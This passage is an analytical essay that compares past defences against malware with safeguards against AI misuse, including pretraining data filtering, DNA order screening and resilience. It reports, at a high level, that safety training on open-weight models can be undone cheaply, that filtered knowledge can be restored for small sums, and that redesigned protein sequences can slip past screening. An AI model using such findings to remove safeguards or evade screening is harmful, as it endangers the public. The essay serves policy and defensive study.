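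The companies also attract close attention. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the subpoenas to mounting public concern about advanced models. Some developers have acted before any law required it. Anthropic, for example, gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company's choice. The companies with the strongest and weakest safeguards face similar publicity and much the same laws, which supports the view that protection depends on each company's choices.

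Liability could make such choices less voluntary. Anderson and Moore noted in 2006 that software vendors had passed most of the risk on to others. AI developers may find this harder. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when a developer publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and promises to meet safety standards, it strengthens the case that reasonable care requires meeting them. A victim could then sue for negligence if the developer fell short, though this might also tempt developers to promise less.

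Others want to limit such lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding developers who join a private oversight scheme by protecting them from certain claims over their users' misuse. Whether that would improve safety depends on how strict the scheme is, because developers with a lenient assessor would no longer have the threat of those claims to make them careful.

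Liability is also limited in the cases that matter most, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, enough to justify heavy spending on safeguards. But a developer worth $500 billion has an expected loss of at most $50 million. Insurance would not easily cover the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, but that catastrophic risks "are another story".

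## What did reduce harm from malware, and the AI counterparts

Liability and insurance can make companies spend more on security, but the benefit depends on what they buy. Several of the most useful measures against malware work even when no one recognises the malware. They remove a type of flaw, limit what a program can reach, or make attacks less profitable. Attackers adapted to all of them, though often by switching to methods that took more work.

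### Languages that rule out a type of flaw

Memory corruption is common in C and C++ because those languages leave the programmer to manage memory. A program can write past the end of a list or use memory after releasing it, and an intruder can exploit either mistake to run code. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that might use it after release. The compiled program also stops if it tries to read or write outside a list.

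Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and left most of the old code in place. Android had 223 memory safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025, such flaws fell below 20 per cent of all flaws in Android for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The usual share in the industry is about 70 per cent.

Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had produced one potential memory safety flaw, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's older C and C++ code. A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but even if the expected number were five or six, the rate would be about 900 times lower than for C and C++. The true gap may be smaller, because people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code.

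Rust does not remove the risk entirely, because about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, which allow some operations that the compiler cannot check. In the one near miss, another defence in the software that allocates memory would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw.

Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Software makers had often put off security because it slowed them down, so a measure that saves time is much easier to adopt.

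Attackers can still exploit other types of flaw, such as a missing permission check, and these other types now make up more than 80 per cent of Android's total. Much Android malware needs no flaw, because attackers persuade people to install it.

### Keeping programs apart

On a traditional PC, a program can read or change almost anything its user can. Phones run each app in a sandbox that normally stops it from reading other apps' data, which limits the damage from malware that gets past a store's review.

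Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, applied the same idea to web pages. It runs pages in separate processes with few privileges, so an intruder who takes over a process still cannot reach the user's files. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), examined a year of flaws in other browsers and found that about 70 per cent of those that let an attacker run code were in the part of the browser that Chrome isolates.

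An attacker needs another flaw to get out of the isolated process. Well-funded attackers responded by collecting flaws and using them in sequence. Ordinary criminals more often get the user to grant access or run the malware. Android banking malware, for example, asks for permission to use accessibility features, which let an app read the screen and press buttons. On PCs, many infostealers arrive as programs that victims download and run themselves, outside the browser's protection.

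### Office files without a macro button

A macro is a small program inside a document, and criminals have used macros in Microsoft Office files to spread malware since 1995. For years, Office disabled macros when it opened a file but showed a button to turn them on. Criminals put a message in the document telling the reader to click the button.

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would remove the button that enables macros in files from the internet. Proofpoint, a company that filters business email, found that attackers' use of macros in attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Many attackers had switched methods before the change reached most users.

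Attackers moved to disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcut files, and combined use of these rose by nearly 175 per cent over the same period. Some later hid malware in OneNote notebooks, until Microsoft restricted those too, and others used web pages to persuade visitors to paste a harmful command into their own computers. Proofpoint counted methods rather than victims, so its figures don't measure how much harm the change prevented.

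Microsoft could have made this change many years earlier. It was reluctant partly because businesses rely on macros, and it suspended the block for a few weeks in July 2022 after customers complained. This is a fairly clear case of a software maker leaving a practical defence unused while other people bore most of the harm.

### Backups and the threat to publish

Encrypting a company's files gives a criminal little power if the company can restore them. To do that, it needs a recent backup that the intruder can't change. Coveware, a ransomware negotiation firm, reports that the share of its cases ending in payment fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 25 per cent in late 2024. Better backups probably contributed, but victims had also learned not to trust criminals' promises.

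Ransomware gangs began looking for their victims' backups first. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57 per cent of those attempts succeeded. When attackers compromised the backups, 67 per cent of organisations paid to recover their data, compared with 36 per cent when the backups survived.

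In late 2019, gangs also began copying files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies. A backup lets the victim get back to work, but it doesn't stop the gang from publishing stolen data such as medical records.

### Payments and servers

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of a criminal business that is hardest to replace. They studied spam, much of which came from botnets. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months, followed the links, and bought some of the advertised medicines, software and imitation luxury goods to see who handled the money.

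Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks processed the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods they studied. A spammer can replace a blocked web address within minutes, but finding another bank willing to take card payments is slow and expensive. The researchers suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain payments to the banks involved.

Companies whose products the spammers were imitating then made test purchases and complained to the card networks. McCoy and colleagues found in *Priceless* (2012) that these complaints got sellers' accounts closed and seriously disrupted their businesses. The sellers looked for new banks and tried to identify test buyers before accepting orders. Ransomware gangs later avoided card payments by demanding cryptocurrency.

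Police have also seized the gangs' infrastructure. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit supplied malware to affiliates, criminals who carried out the attacks and shared the ransom. According to the agency, by May LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent, and its number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69.

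LockBit had a new website within a week, but its business did not recover as quickly. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that LockBit's income fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of 2024. Total ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The raid cannot account for the whole fall, because another large group, BlackCat, also shut down in 2024 and fewer victims were paying.

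Many affiliates joined rival gangs, including RansomHub. LockBit released a new version of its malware in September 2025 and soon had new victims. The raid therefore weakened one group for about a year and a half, but it did not stop ransomware, and complaints to the FBI rose again in 2025.

These pressures should also work against criminals who use AI. A fraudster who uses a model to write emails still needs a way to collect the money.

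### Models that never learned the dangerous material

The closest AI counterpart to a memory-safe language is a model whose developer removed dangerous material from its training data. The developer does not have to recognise a harmful request if the model lacks the information needed to answer it.

In an experiment described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in pretraining data, then trained new models without it. The models kept their useful abilities, but their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 per cent. On a test where guessing earns 25 per cent, that would mean a drop from, say, 55 to 45 per cent.

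Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because their users can often undo safety training with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests and resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed. The University of Oxford (2025) describes the method as more than ten times as effective as earlier ones.

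Ten thousand steps would cost an attacker little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. This assumes the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to train a model. Coding agents may increasingly supply that skill, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* expects this to be one way AI weakens such safeguards.

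### A filter on viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them from UK AISI, tested the method on protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights. Some have cited filtering as a reason to do so, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

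The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99 per cent of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent on viral ones.

The filter was therefore selective, but its effect was uneven. Retroviruses accounted for most of the lost ability, and some other virus families showed almost no loss in mutation prediction. The tests measured skill at predicting proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm.

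Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, this took about $1 of computing for a model with 150 million parameters, $15 for one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. They left out the cost of finding the data, because most of it is public. Training only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, still closed 63 per cent of the original gap in predicting viral mutations.

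The cost rises with model size. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000, more than the $30,000 budget of the novices whom Clymer and colleagues consider. This estimate is a long extrapolation from small, specialised models, and many of the largest models use only some of their parameters at a time, which would make the training cheaper.

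Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly did worse on those families alone and did not make up the loss by learning from the others. Keeping new data on a dangerous family out of public collections could therefore help, but it would not affect data that people already have.

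The comparison with Rust also has a limit. An attacker usually cannot rewrite the software on a victim's phone to reintroduce a flaw that Rust prevented, but an attacker with their own copy of an open-weight model can put back what the developer removed. Filtering should last longer in a hosted model whose developer controls any further training, although a user may still be able to supply some of the missing information in a prompt.

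### Hacking skills without hacking data

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, tried a similar approach against cyberattacks before it published the model's weights in November 2026. It removed security-related data but kept general coding tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company made these cuts in the later stages of training. The model was built on Kimi K3, whose original training was already complete.

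Moonshot then gave its models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often they produced a working exploit within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
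| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and an attacker who wanted the lost ability could use DeepSeek's model instead.

The result supports an argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that hacking ability comes mainly from general reasoning and coding. A model that understands a program well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it. Filtering may work better for biology because more of the danger lies in specialised facts, which a model cannot easily work out for itself.

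Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. The release may have met the company's aim, since Moonshot puts the model behind the best closed models. But that aim still allows open models to become better at hacking, as long as closed models do so first.

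Maier calls Moonshot's comparison of the same model with and without the cuts rare and valuable. If other developers published similar comparisons, outsiders could see how much their filtering achieves.

### Making the targets harder to attack

Defenders can also protect what a misused model would help to attack. In biology, for example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse it if it matches.

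This resembles signature scanning and has a similar weakness, because AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools, recently patched for this problem, on redesigned sequences split into short pieces. Two of the tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), which exceeds the standard in the US government's screening framework. The other two did better after being upgraded. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other ways of screening, because AI design tools keep improving.

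DNA suppliers have some advantages over antivirus companies. They know where they are sending an order, can ask what the customer wants it for, and can hold a suspicious order until someone has checked it. But screening protects the public only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a malicious buyer can order from any supplier that doesn't.

In cybersecurity, hardening means fixing flaws before attackers find them, as Project Glasswing tries to do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* proposes going further by training AI agents to carry out whole attacks inside closed, audited test networks. Developers would then use the findings to train agents that only defend. These attacks could show defenders which flaws a real attacker would use, and so which to fix first. But the proposal would also create the tools that the paper expects to leak or spread, so its benefits depend on containing the attack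 agents and repairing flaws quickly.

### The case for resilience

Resilience is a society's ability to limit damage and recover when an attack succeeds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. They favour a broad set of defences, and making models safe is only one of them.

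An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that open-weight models and wide access to hosted ones leave the public at most a few months behind the best AI. If restrictions can gain only that much time, it argues, resilience is the urgent investment. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities, which fits this estimate.

The history of malware supports the argument too. Backups and isolation reduce harm even when the malware is new. They work equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, and they don't depend on every AI developer being careful. It is harder to establish that resilience is the *most* neglected defence, because it covers so many activities that the spending is hard to add up. Kapoor and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because they announced a new organisation to work on these problems.

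Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI capabilities, and the companies that take 43 days to install an urgent patch are an example.

### What nobody can restore

A company can restore encrypted files from a backup, but deaths in a pandemic are irreversible. The disease also keeps spreading while the response is getting started. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021.

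Much depends on the early weeks of an outbreak. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days. If a vaccine takes 100 days, infections would double 20 times, to about 105 million. If cleaner indoor air and good masks lengthened the doubling time to ten days, infections would double only 10 times, to about 102,000. Producing the vaccine in 50 days would have the same effect. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour and become immune, so the first total is too high, but a delay still does far more harm than it does with most malware.

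Resilience against a pandemic therefore depends more on equipment and plans prepared before the outbreak than on recovery afterwards. Until those exist, controls on AI models and DNA orders have to prevent a larger share of the harm than antivirus products did. Governments will probably have to pay for stockpiled masks and early-warning systems, because these mainly protect people other than the buyer, whereas a company that buys backups gets most of the benefit itself.
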